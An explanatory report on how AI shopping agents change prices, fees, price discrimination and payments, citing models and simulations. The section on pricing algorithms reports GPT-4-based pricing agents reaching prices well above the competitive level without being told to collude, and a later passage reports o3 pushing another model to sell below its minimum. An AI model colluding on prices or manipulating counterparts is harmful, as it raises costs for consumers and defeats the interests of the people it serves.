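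1. A seller can always charge $100 and sell to its own 40 customers. This earns $4,000, so it never settles for less.
2. The sellers can't both stay at one price. If both charge $90, either can drop to $89.99 and win all 20 comparers.
3. Undercutting stops paying at $66.67. A seller that wins every comparer at that price earns 60 × $66.67 = $4,000, which it could have had by charging $100. So both sellers keep moving between $66.67 and $100, and do so unpredictably, since a rival could undercut a predictable price. Shoppers experience this as sales.
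4. Every price a seller uses must earn the same on average, or the seller would drop the worse ones. At $100 it earns $4,000, because its rival is almost certainly cheaper. Each seller therefore averages $4,000.
5. Together they take $8,000 from 100 buyers, all of whom buy, so the average price paid is $80.

For any m, the same steps give

average price paid = v(1 − m)

which falls from $80 to $20 as m rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

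To see what each group pays, let F(p) be the chance that the rival charges less than p. Step 4 then requires

p × [(1 − m)/2 + m(1 − F(p))] = v(1 − m)/2

Buyers without agents pay the average of the prices that this equation generates, which is

v × (1 − m)/(2m) × ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]

| Share of buyers who compare | Lowest price charged | Average paid without an agent | Average paid with an agent | Average over all buyers |
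|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $66.67 | $81.09 | $75.63 | $80 |
| 50% | $33.33 | $54.93 | $45.07 | $50 |
| 80% | $11.11 | $27.47 | $18.13 | $20 |

As agents spread, buyers without them gain almost as much as buyers who have them. When the share of buyers who compare prices rises from 20% to 80%, someone who never compares pays about $54 less. Getting an agent when the share was still 20% would have saved that person only about $5. Most of the benefit of an agent goes to other buyers, so people have less reason to get one than would be good for buyers as a group.

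The fall is this steep only because the headphones cost nothing to make. Agents can reduce a seller's margin but not its costs, so if each unit costs c, the average price is c + (v − c)(1 − m). If a bag of coffee costs the shop $6 and is worth $9 to buyers, the average price falls from $8.40 to $6.60, or 21%, over the same range.

In Varian's own version, each seller has a fixed cost, such as rent, and new sellers enter until none makes a profit. The average price is still v(1 − m), but the number of sellers is proportional to the number of buyers who don't compare prices. If the share of buyers who compare rose from 20% to 80%, three-quarters of the sellers would close.

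An agent counts toward m only if it compares offers, and the models in Microsoft's simulated market often took the first one. If half of all buyers had agents that compared on 40% of purchases, and nobody else compared, m would be 0.2 and the average price would be $80, not $50. People who check prices themselves also count, so m was well above zero before agents existed. Agents now account for roughly 0.05% of online spending, so they would lower the average price in this example by about five cents at most.

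### When sellers quote agents separately

Buyers without agents gain because each seller has to offer everyone the same price. *Discriminating Against Captive Customers* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2018) analyzes what happens if sellers can tell which customers compare prices. Sellers compete for those customers until the price falls to cost, which is zero here. Everyone else sees only one seller, which charges them the full $100.

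With m at 0.8, agents now get the headphones for nothing instead of $18.13, while a buyer without an agent pays $100 instead of $27.47. The change doesn't show up in the average price, which is still $20 because each seller's profit still equals what it can make from its own captive customers.

The average stays the same only if the two sellers are alike and each buyer wants exactly one unit. If people buy less when the price is higher, separate quotes from similar sellers hurt buyers overall, because captive customers give up purchases worth more to them than they cost to supply.

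Separate quotes can lower the average price if the sellers are very different. Suppose half of all buyers have agents and the other half know only one big shop, while a small shop sells only to agents. If each shop must charge everybody the same price, the big shop never goes below $50, because selling to everyone at $50 earns no more than charging $100 to the buyers who know no other shop. The small shop can therefore charge at least $50 too, and the average price is $75. With separate quotes, both shops compete for the agents while the big shop still charges the other buyers $100, and the average falls to $50. But buyers without agents then pay $100 instead of about $85.

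Sellers may only be able to guess which buyers compare prices. Armstrong and Vickers show that an imperfect signal of this can raise profits and prices, even when the sellers are alike. Each seller then competes less hard for the customers it believes to be its own, so the other seller can more easily win them at a high price.

### What comparison sites did to prices

The early internet was a good test of the argument because it suddenly made prices easy to compare. In the late 1990s, some commentators expected online shops to end up selling at cost. Brynjolfsson and Smith (2000), in *Frictionless Commerce?*, collected over 8,500 prices for books and CDs from 41 online and conventional retailers. Online prices were 9–16% lower, depending on whether they counted taxes, delivery and the cost of going to the shop. Part of that difference may reflect online shops' lower costs rather than tougher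 competition.

Online retailers' prices also differed from each other, by an average of 33% for books and 25% for CDs. A given book is the same at every shop, so many customers either weren't comparing prices or were willing to pay more at a shop they knew. Brynjolfsson and Smith point to branding, awareness and trust as reasons for the differences. An agent could make awareness matter less by checking shops its user has never heard of, but it would still need some way to judge whether an unknown shop will deliver.

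Life insurance gives cleaner evidence, because comparison sites covered some policies and not others. *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* (Brown and Goolsbee, 2002) estimates that the internet cut the price of term life insurance by 8–15%, and finds no similar fall for types of insurance that the sites didn't cover. The spread of prices first widened as more people went online and then narrowed. The gap between the two groups in the table above also widened and then narrowed, from $5.46 to $9.86 and then to $9.34.

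Both studies support the direction of Varian's argument, but neither found anything like a fall from $80 to $20. One reason is that when comparison becomes easy, sellers can make it harder again.

### Sellers that make comparison harder

*Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied retailers that sold computer memory through the price search engine Pricewatch. For the cheapest memory modules, a 1% higher price reduced a retailer's sales by about 20%. Retailers could list a poor module at a very low price to attract customers to their own sites, then sell them a better one. Customers were much less sensitive to the price of the better modules, so efficient retailers earned enough on them to survive despite the intense price competition on the cheapest ones.

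An agent that knows exactly what it needs should resist this kind of upselling. It may still struggle with complicated fees, and a seller who states every fee truthfully can still profit if the agent gets the total wrong. Shahidi and colleagues list price obfuscation among the problems that agents could bring to markets.

Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, tested this with two simulated sellers of subscriptions. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to describe its fees: directly, with the clauses reordered, or with quantities that the buyer had to convert. The description never changed what the buyer would pay. The buyer was a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which could take either offer or neither. Ning ran every combination of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios and compared two ways to help the buyer:

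- With a calculator, the model turned each contract into a formula, and ordinary code worked out the totals and chose the better offer.
- With disclosure, the model received the correct totals and chose for itself.

On a fixed set of offers, the calculator found the best option 84% of the time, compared with 69% with disclosure. Ning then looked for patterns of behavior in which neither seller would gain by changing course alone, and used the one that was worst for the buyer. By that measure, consumer surplus was 53 with disclosure and 33 with the calculator, in the simulation's own units.

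The two kinds of help gave sellers different incentives. Suppose the rival charges a markup of 4 and makes its description confusing by reordering the clauses. Against buyers with calculators, a seller that did the same earned 28.2. It earned only 17.7 if it described the same price plainly, and 20.4 if it kept the confusing description but dropped the markup to zero, so it had no reason to make either change. With disclosure, a plainly described offer earned 34.2 at zero markup and 31.9 at a markup of 4, so the seller earned more by cutting its price.

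In one scenario where the calculator failed, the first subscription cost 166.8 and was worth 288 to the buyer, while the second cost 288 and was worth 348, so the first was the better buy. The model left charges out of its formulas and got total costs of 129 and 162. The code did the arithmetic correctly but chose the second subscription, which halved the buyer's surplus.

The ranking of the two methods is uncertain because disclosure's advantage ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved the game again. The disclosed totals were also free and always correct, and sellers could not choose a markup below zero.

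The result may matter less for stronger models. Ning proves that if a buyer always calculates the true total and chooses the best offer, the seller gains nothing from a confusing description, so even a tiny cost of writing one deters it. Models from late 2026 should misread far fewer contracts than an 8-billion-parameter model does. But fewer mistakes don't guarantee low prices, because a few errors can be enough to keep prices high if they occur on the offers that make sellers the most money. When the same small model had much more room to reason, it chose correctly 87% of the time in a subset of 12 scenarios, but its worst-case surplus was still slightly negative.

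### Who pays when agents avoid the fees

In Varian's model, buyers who compare help everyone else. Fees can reverse this, a contrast Armstrong (2015) explores in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*. Suppose a car rental company needs $80 per customer to break even. It charges $68 for the car and $12 for an optional extra that costs the company nothing and that customers forget to cancel. If agents cancel the extra for half of the customers, the company collects an average of only $6 in fees and has to raise the rental price to $74. Customers with agents now pay $74, while those without pay $86, $6 more than before.

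*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a market of this kind, with language models playing the renters, the assistants and six rental companies. Each company set a daily price, a refueling charge of up to $15 and a pre-ticked extra of up to $12. Half of the 200 renters got an assistant, which could cancel the extra online once the renter had approved its plan. Only the renter could refuel the car. Another 10% of renters never had an assistant, so the researchers could track how they fared.

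Huang and Xiao ran each market with companies that couldn't react and with companies that could. The average results over 30 markets were:

| Result, per renter and day | Change |
|---|---|
| Saving with an assistant, companies can't react | $13.70 |
| Saving with an assistant, companies react | $8.70 |
| Rise in the daily rental price | $4.40 |
| Extra cost to renters who never had an assistant | $0.40 (range −$0.60 to $1.30) |

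Companies recovered roughly half of their lost fee income, entirely by raising daily prices. A simpler simulation, in which companies followed fixed rules, had predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more. Those renters avoided most of that increase because companies also cut the fees. They paid for the extra on 30% fewer rentals.

The $8.70 probably overstates what people would keep. About $3.70 of it comes from days when an unassisted renter failed to book any car and had to spend $120 on taxis, which happened on about one day in six in the researchers' initial tests. Those renters were simulated, and real people who need a car usually manage to book one. The remaining $5 comes from lower bills. Lower bills saved roughly $10 on the first day, before companies had adjusted, so the companies took back about half of the saving that seems most relevant to people.

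The simulated renters also opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, though they often failed to act on what they read. In field research, by contrast, at most 1% of shoppers open a software license. Real customers who never read the terms would be easier to charge, so the burden on people without agents could be larger than $0.40.

The companies' behavior made more difference than the quality of the assistants. Renters without assistants paid up to $5.60 more in variants where companies defended large fees, and $4.70 less in one where companies followed a pricing tool that had stopped recommending fees. Companies could also block the assistants by requiring customers to phone to cancel. In that case, 13% of assisted renters canceled in time, compared with 97% when the assistant could cancel online.

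### Better choices can allow higher prices

Even an agent that compares products perfectly can raise prices if it gives less weight to price than the person it replaces. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this in a theoretical model with three products of different quality. A shopping site displays two, and another seller offers the third elsewhere. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two on display and give too much weight to either price or quality, whichever differs proportionally more between them. In the model's equilibrium this is always price, so sellers have to keep prices low to make a sale.

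An AI that can see all three products can help as either an assistant or an agent. The assistant shortlists the two best for each shopper, who then compares them with the same bias as before. The agent picks the best one itself. Guo and colleagues call this delegation, although the shopper still approves the purchase. Their results would be the same if the agent also decided whether to buy.

For example, suppose the keenest buyer would pay $100 for the best headphones, $70 for the middle ones and $20 for the basic ones. Other buyers' values are spread evenly between zero and these amounts. Production costs nothing, and shoppers give quality only 60% of its proper weight. The formulas of Guo and colleagues then give these prices:

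| Headphones | People compare best and middle | People compare best and basic | Agent chooses among all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $10.91 | $25.26 | $17.87 |
| Middle | $3.82 | Not on display | $5.74 |
| Basic | Not on display | $2.53 | $0.82 |

If the site used to show the best and basic headphones, the agent lowers both prices by adding a close rival, and no buyer is worse off. If it used to show the best and middle ones, both prices rise by at least half and consumer surplus falls, even though buyers now have more choice. The price increase comes entirely from removing the shoppers' bias. Unbiased shoppers would already have been paying $18.18 for the best headphones and $6.36 for the middle ones, and the agent would have lowered both prices slightly.

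A shortlist can also raise prices. Suppose three companies sell basic, mid-range and top headphones. An assistant shows keen buyers the mid-range and top pairs, and shows everyone else the basic and mid-range pairs. The mid-range maker charges everyone the same price, so if it cuts that price to win customers from the basic pair, keen buyers pay less too. It may therefore give up on the cheaper end of the market and keep its price higher, which leaves the maker of the top pair with less price competition.

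Shortlists can also mislead a buyer when prices fall. Someone who used to choose the best headphones over a basic pair may now see the best pair next to a mid-range one. The best pair is cheaper than before and still the right choice, and the assistant ranks it first. But its extra price now looks large for the smaller gain in quality, so the buyer chooses the mid-range pair and gives up quality worth more to them than the money they save. An agent that chooses by itself avoids this mistake.

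In the model, a site that cares only about its commission earns at least as much with the agent as with the shortlist, whenever both have a stable outcome. But the arrangement the site prefers can leave buyers better or worse off than they would be with no AI at all.

The model has only three products, and it gives the AI perfect knowledge of each buyer's taste. Real agents can focus on price as much as the shoppers in the model do. In experiments by Cherep and colleagues, telling an agent that its user was on a tight budget made price dominate its choices. If many people tell their agents this, they may get worse headphones than they would like, but they will also keep downward pressure on prices.

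### Pricing algorithms on the other side

Sellers are automating as well. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, couldn't communicate, and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most over time. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

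Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so it was doubtful that the same would happen in a real shop. Language models need far fewer rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Their instructions never mentioned collusion, but small changes to the wording affected how high the prices went.

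There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German gas stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their margins rose only if both had adopted it.

One might expect AI buyers to break up this kind of collusion, since a seller that undercuts its rival would win so many more customers. In the example with 100 buyers, suppose both sellers hold their price at $100 and earn $5,000 each per round. If one undercuts by a cent, the other responds by competing normally from the next round on:

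| Share of buyers who compare | Gain from undercutting, once | Loss in every later round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $4,000 | $4,000 |

When more buyers compare prices, a seller gains more by undercutting but loses more in each round of the price war that follows, and the two increases are equal. Holding the price at $100 is therefore worthwhile if a seller values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more now, however many buyers compare. So in this model AI buyers don't make collusion harder to sustain, but they do increase what it costs the average buyer, from $20 if 20% of buyers compare to $80 if 80% do. The larger gain from collusion would give sellers more reason to let software set their prices.

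AI buyers can still make collusion harder in other ways, such as by comparing more sellers. Collusion among n sellers requires δ to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten sellers. Most firms are patient enough to meet even that threshold if they change prices every day, but larger groups also find it harder to coordinate. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, four sellers got only 56% of the way to monopoly profits, compared with 85% for two.

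Standing authorizations with a price trigger, like those in Amazon's Auto Buy, could have a bigger effect. Suppose 400 agents are waiting to buy the headphones when the price drops below $90. A seller that cuts its price to $89 collects $35,600 from them before its rival's software can react. If the seller loses $4,000 a round in the price war, it would take nine rounds to cancel that gain. This only works for products people can wait to buy, so it would lower the price of headphones more than the price of oat milk.

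Agents could also reward the seller that cuts its price first by continuing to buy from it for a while after its rival matches the cut. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied marketplaces that give price-cutters extra exposure. They found that such rules can benefit buyers even when patient sellers are trying to collude. In simulations with learning algorithms, however, the marketplace may have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally. One shopper's agent buys far too little to influence sellers this way. A company whose agents shop for millions of people could, but the agents would sometimes have to pass over an equally good or slightly cheaper offer today to keep prices lower later.

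## Can sellers charge different agents different prices?

Price discrimination means charging buyers different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. It takes three forms:

- By individual. A shop quotes Ana $9 for a bag of coffee because it expects her to pay that much, and quotes her neighbor $7.
- By group. A software company charges students less than everyone else.
- By version. An airline offers everyone a flexible ticket and a cheaper one that allows no changes, and travelers sort themselves.

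All three depend on the same conditions. The seller needs some market power, or customers charged the higher price will buy elsewhere. It also needs information about what buyers would pay, though a rough idea of how buyers differ is enough when it sells different versions. Resale has to be difficult, or people who get the low price will resell to those who don't. AI buyers can undermine market power and make resale easier, but they may also reveal more about their users than a web browser does.

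### A $200 budget and a $120 rival

Ana wants headphones that cost a shop $80 to supply. She would pay up to $200, and another shop sells the same pair for $120. Other buyers' limits range evenly from $100 to $200. If her agent mentions the $200, the first shop can quote her $199. If the agent withholds it, the shop has to treat her like any other buyer, and its best price depends on how many agents check the other shop:

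| Agents that check the other shop | Ana pays if her agent reveals $200 | Ana pays if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $199 | $140 |
| 40% | $167 on average | $120 |
| All | $120 | $120 |

If no agents check, a shop charging $p sells to 200 − p of every 100 buyers and earns (p − 80)(200 − p), which is highest at $140. If 40% of agents check, the shop loses those customers at any price above $120. It would then earn $2,160 per 100 buyers at $140 but $3,200 at $120, so it charges everyone $120.

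A shop that knows Ana's budget can set a price for her separately. If it quotes $199, it has a 60% chance of earning a $119 margin, which averages $71.40. If it matches the rival's price, it earns a certain $40. It therefore quotes $199, and would match the rival only if the chance of her agent checking the rival's price were above 66%.

Revealing the budget does no harm if the agent always gets a second quote. Hiding it is worth a lot when the agent takes the first offer, as agents in Microsoft's simulated market often did. It also matters when the seller has no rival, as with the only direct flight to a small town. AP2 normally hides a spending cap from the merchant, but this doesn't help if the agent mentions the cap in conversation.

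### Resale and coupons

If a shop quotes Ana $199 and a student $110, the student could buy a second pair and sell it to her for $150. Few people bother, because finding each other and arranging delivery takes effort. Agents could do most of that work, so sellers would find it hard to sustain price gaps much larger than the cost of postage and the risk of a fake. Resale is less of a threat for plane tickets and hotel bookings, which are usually in a specific person's name.

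An agent can also look for a better price by disguising itself. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, notes that informed shoppers might use a private browsing session or a virtual private network to avoid higher personalized prices. Few people do this for a bag of coffee, but an agent could do it for every purchase. A seller can respond by showing prices only to customers who log in.

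Agents also defeat price discrimination that relies on inconvenience. A $1.50 coupon that takes ten minutes to find attracts people who value those ten minutes at less than $1.50. Ana values them at $2, so she pays the full price. Once everyone's agent finds the coupon in a second, it no longer separates buyers by how much they value their time, and the seller will probably withdraw it. Offering versions that differ in quality is safer for the seller, since an agent will still buy a flexible ticket for a user who needs one.

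### What a conversation gives away

An agent that uses a fresh browser and a single-use card gives a seller little browsing history, and its mouse movements reveal nothing about Ana. But she has to tell the agent something about herself, and that can affect how it talks to the seller.

In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) measured how much a seller could learn this way. A buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones by chatting with a seller's agent, which had five models priced from $50 to $400. The buyer's agent had a short description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive home system. The researchers had assigned each description a willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, but the buyer's agent never saw that figure. The seller's agent had instructions to be honest and not to ask about budgets.

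After up to four exchanges, a separate model read the transcript and estimated the most that the buyer would pay. It had no price list, though it could see any prices that came up in the chat. For comparison, other buyers' agents got a budget in dollars, strict instructions to keep it secret, and no description of the user. The main experiment had 720 conversations, 60 for each description or budget. These are the average estimates:

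| Assigned limit | Description | Description without money words | Description, with identity cut from transcript | Secret budget only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $142 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $130 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $171 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $215 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $236 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $520 | $486 | $222 |
| Average error | $48 | $58 | $50 | $92 |
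| Slope | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The slope is how many dollars the estimate rises when the assigned limit rises by one dollar. With a description, it was 1.00. The estimates were still off by $48 on average, but always guessing $175 would be off by $117.

Cutting every mention of the user's job, hobbies and finances from the transcript barely helped, because the agent's remaining questions still suggested how much the user would pay. The student's agent questioned whether better headphones were worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about driver impedance and didn't object to the $400 pair. Rewriting the descriptions without words like "budget" or "afford" helped somewhat more.

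Giving the agent a secret budget instead of a description of the buyer was by far the best protection in the experiment. Alavi and Nozari treat this as a comparison rather than a remedy, and conclude that instructions to the agent can't stop the leak. But Ana could do the same by giving her agent a budget and a list of features without saying who she is. Her agent might then choose less suitable headphones. The study didn't measure this, or test an agent that had both a description and a secret budget.

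Alavi and Nozari propose three untested remedies: a go-between that turns the description into a generic request, a different persona for each session, and pooling many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. An agent that reads listed prices instead of chatting should also reveal much less.

The estimates would be valuable to a seller, even with their errors. If one buyer from each row were shopping for a pair of headphones that cost nothing to supply, the best single price would bring in $600, for example from three buyers paying $200 each. If the seller charged each buyer 25% less than the average estimate in the "Description" column, the student wouldn't buy, but the other five would pay about $1,060 in total. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so the real gain would be smaller.

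There are also reasons to doubt that a real shop would do as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the estimating model was judging a copy of itself. The researchers set the "true" limits from their own idea of what such people would pay, and three different descriptions of a $300 buyer produced average estimates from $290 to $480. The estimating model was also partly detecting which headphones the agent liked. Someone who asks about the $400 pair probably has more to spend, but that doesn't show what they would pay for the $150 pair.

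### Finding the limit by haggling

A seller can also discover a buyer's limit by starting with a high price and lowering it. A buyer who accepts early pays more than one who holds out. This only works if the buyer loses something by waiting, and an agent's time is worth almost nothing, so in principle agents should be hard to exploit this way.

In practice, whether sellers can charge different agents different prices depends heavily on the model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations in which five models from 2025 bought from and sold to each other. Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum. The seller named a price first, and the two had up to ten rounds to agree.

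OpenAI's o3 was the best at both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and it then made large concessions to close the deal. On average, it captured 77% of the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It conceded fastest and kept only 24% of the gap, yet it reached the fewest agreements, 86% of those possible, compared with 98% for o3.

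For a seller that would accept $100 and a buyer that would pay $200, the average shares imply these prices:

| Seller | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | $188 |
| o3 | o3 | $168 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | $138 |

Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's approach as first-degree price discrimination, which means setting a separate price for each buyer. This description is only partly convincing. Every pair of models negotiated over the same 600 listings, so the $20 difference between the first two rows reflects how well the buyer's model bargains. It doesn't show whether a richer user would pay more than a poorer one. A shop could still profit from the difference by recognizing which model it is dealing with and adjusting its opening price.

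Buyers can use the same methods against sellers. Even when no price could suit both sides, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations. Training small open models on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains, although they closed fewer deals.

### When two fair rules prevent a sale

If haggling between agents becomes expensive or unpredictable, both sides may prefer fixed rules. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller that promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value, and a buyer who insists on at least a share σ. Each agent applies its rule to its own estimate of that value, m_S for the seller and m_B for the buyer. They can trade only if

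(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

Suppose the shop's agent sets a price that leaves Ana 20% of the headphones' value to her, and her own agent requires at least 20%. The shop's agent estimates that value at $200, so it asks for $160. Her agent estimates it at $150, so it won't pay more than $120. There is no sale, even though the headphones cost the shop only $80. To make the sale, the shop would have to leave Ana 40% of the value by its own estimate.

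Proof that the shop followed its rule wouldn't help here, because the rule produced the $160 price. Evidence for the shop's estimate might help by convincing Ana's agent that she would like the headphones more than it thought. She would then pay more, so Xie warns that verification can benefit the seller as well as the buyer.

Proof that a seller follows a rule is useful when the buyer suspects the seller of breaking it. In one of Xie's numerical examples, such proof leads the seller to choose restrained prices and the buyer to relax her limit, and the seller earns 29% more before paying for the system. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper has no data from real agents.

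Sellers also have a reason not to overcharge buyers who remember past prices. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the company later discounted. Seeing the deeper discounts reduced these customers' later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. An agent could keep a record of every excessive quote, including those it refused. But in Xie's model, this deterrent weakens if the seller can return under a new name.

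### Personal prices in real shops

The evidence that companies can set individual prices is much stronger than the evidence that they often do. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that retailers can use a person's location, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts to tailor prices. The staff based their findings on documents from companies such as Mastercard and Accenture, which offer pricing services to retailers. The law firm BCLP pointed out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff's main paper discussed only hypothetical uses. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, objected that the staff hadn't yet established the effects on prices.

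*FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results, though the price of each thermometer is the same for everyone. This tactic should work well on agents that favor products at the top of the page.

Tests by outsiders have found that sellers charge different buyers different prices, but usually not prices set for each individual. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative reported that over 400 volunteers checking grocery prices on Instacart had found differences of up to 23% for the same item at the same shop. Instacart said that these were random price tests that didn't use personal data, and it ended them later that month. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing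 as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes another test, in which a San Francisco reporter changed his browser's location and saw lower prices for New York hotel rooms. That is price discrimination by group, though we can't tell from one reporter's test how common it is.

Smalley calls the public evidence limited. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in pricing, so more evidence may become public.

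These cases all involve people shopping for themselves, and the studies of agents by Alavi and Nozari and by Bergemann and colleagues are simulations. To catch a shop charging agents differently, an auditor would have to send an agent and a person to the same page at the same time, and repeat the test with several models and user descriptions. Agents still spend too little for most shops to have much reason to set separate prices for them.

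### What the law requires

US law on personal prices is changing quickly, and most of it predates AI buyers or ignores them:

- New York State has required disclosure since November 2025. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.
- New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on November 12, 2026 to ban the practice, with exceptions for loyalty programs and genuine discounts. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) reports that the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature two days later and takes effect a year after becoming law.
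- Seattle passed a ban in October, and Smalley lists New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states that already have one. New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June, but in mid-November the governor still hadn't signed it.
- The FTC proposed a national policy in August 2026. It would treat undisclosed personal pricing as a likely violation of the law against unfair or deceptive practices, but Ferguson says that the agency has no power to ban personal prices in all circumstances.

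A notice may do more good with agents than with people, who tend to ignore small print. Ana could tell her agent to get two more quotes whenever it sees a notice. But the notice is useless if the agent isn't looking for it and nobody else sees the page.

Alavi and Nozari argue that rules about disclosed data can't cover what an agent reveals by its behavior. The FTC's draft seems broader than such rules. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), it covers prices based on inferences about a consumer, such as their willingness to pay or how likely they are to comparison shop. An inference drawn from a transcript would appear to count, but it would be hard to prove that a shop had made one.

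Two other practices are harder to classify. A shop might quote higher prices to every agent whose model bargains poorly, but which model an agent runs on may not count as personal data. A shop might also haggle with agents. The draft asks for disclosure where consumers reasonably expect that their data won't affect the price, and someone who sends an agent to haggle may not expect that.

### When different prices help poorer buyers

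Banning personal prices can leave some people unable to buy. Ben would pay up to $100 for the headphones that Ana values at $200. If they are the only two customers and the shop must set one price, it makes a profit of $120 by charging $200 and selling only to Ana, or $40 by charging $100 and selling to both. The shop therefore charges $200, and Ben goes without. If it can charge them different prices, it might offer Ben a pair for $95, which leaves both him and the shop better off.

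The result changes if there are more people like Ben. With six Bens for every Ana, the shop earns $140 by charging everyone $100, so it already serves them all, and Ana keeps a surplus of $100. Personal pricing would then take most of her surplus and do little for the others.

The best-known field evidence falls between these cases. Dubé and Misra (2023), whom Xie cites, estimated that personal prices would raise a company's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. They also estimated that over 60% of customers would pay less, but that total consumer surplus would fall by 23% because the other customers would lose more in total. The customers were businesses using the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, so the study doesn't show whether poor households would benefit.

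Willingness to pay also depends on more than wealth. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Even people with little money might pay more in that situation because they are afraid of being stranded.

Pricing by transcript could go wrong in a similar way. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the buyer with an assigned limit of $50 was a graduate student. When the description didn't mention money, the average estimate for this buyer was $142, higher than the estimate for the nursing student whose limit was $100. A poorer buyer may therefore need an agent that makes her tight budget obvious.

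If agents can get a discount by saying that their users are students, every agent has a reason to say so, and sellers will stop believing it. Discounts that require proof, such as a student card, avoid this problem, and New York City's bill would still allow them. Hiding information doesn't always help buyers either. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models buyers who can hide their enthusiasm for a product from a seller that studies their social media activity. Only the keenest buyers do this, and they can end up worse off because the seller adjusts its prices in response.

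Bargaining could be worse for poorer buyers if good agents are expensive. At the prices in Bergemann and colleagues' study, o3 cost several times as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash and would have saved its user $20 on the headphones. But cost and skill were only loosely related. DeepSeek-V3, the cheapest of the five models, did slightly better as a buyer than GPT-4.1, which cost about seven times as much.

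## Can data and software be sold to agents by the request?

Software companies already sell many services by the request. A developer who wants weather data or answers from a language model opens an account, enters a card number and receives an API key. The key is a secret string that identifies the account. Her program sends it with each request, and the provider charges the card once a month. Other providers sell a flat subscription with a monthly allowance of requests.

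Unless an agent can pay per request, somebody has to open an account before it can buy data. Suppose Ana's agent wants to know whether $120 is a good price for headphones, and a data company sells the price history of any product for 3 cents. Signing up would take five minutes of Ana's time, worth $1, to get a 3-cent answer. A $10 monthly subscription would be cheaper than paying 3 cents per request only if her agent made more than 333 requests a month. If the agent can pay per request, it spends 3 cents and owes nothing more.

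Sellers have a reason to prefer subscriptions, because people overestimate how much they will use them. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found that gym members on monthly contracts paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. An agent that counts its own requests would cancel a subscription that cost more than paying per request. A data company that switches to charging per request should expect to lose what it earns from subscribers who barely use the service.

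### What a three-cent purchase costs

A typical US fee for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a 3-cent request, that comes to just over 30 cents, so the seller would lose about 27 cents. The seller would have to charge at least $4.23 per request to keep the fee to a tenth of the price.

An x402 payment has no fixed card fee, but someone has to pay the blockchain's network fee, known as gas. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates this cost for 136.7 million payments on Base, the Coinbase-built blockchain that carries much of x402's traffic. Its main estimate is $355,583 in total, or 0.26 cents per payment, and a broader sample of fees gives 0.10 cents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) puts the fee at about 0.12 cents, a fifth of the median Base payment of 0.6 cents.

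| How the agent pays for a 3-cent request | Cost of the payment | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Card, one charge per request | 30.1 cents | 1,003% |
| Card, 1,000 requests bought in advance for $30 | 0.12 cents | 4% |
| x402, one payment per request | 0.10–0.26 cents | 3–9% |

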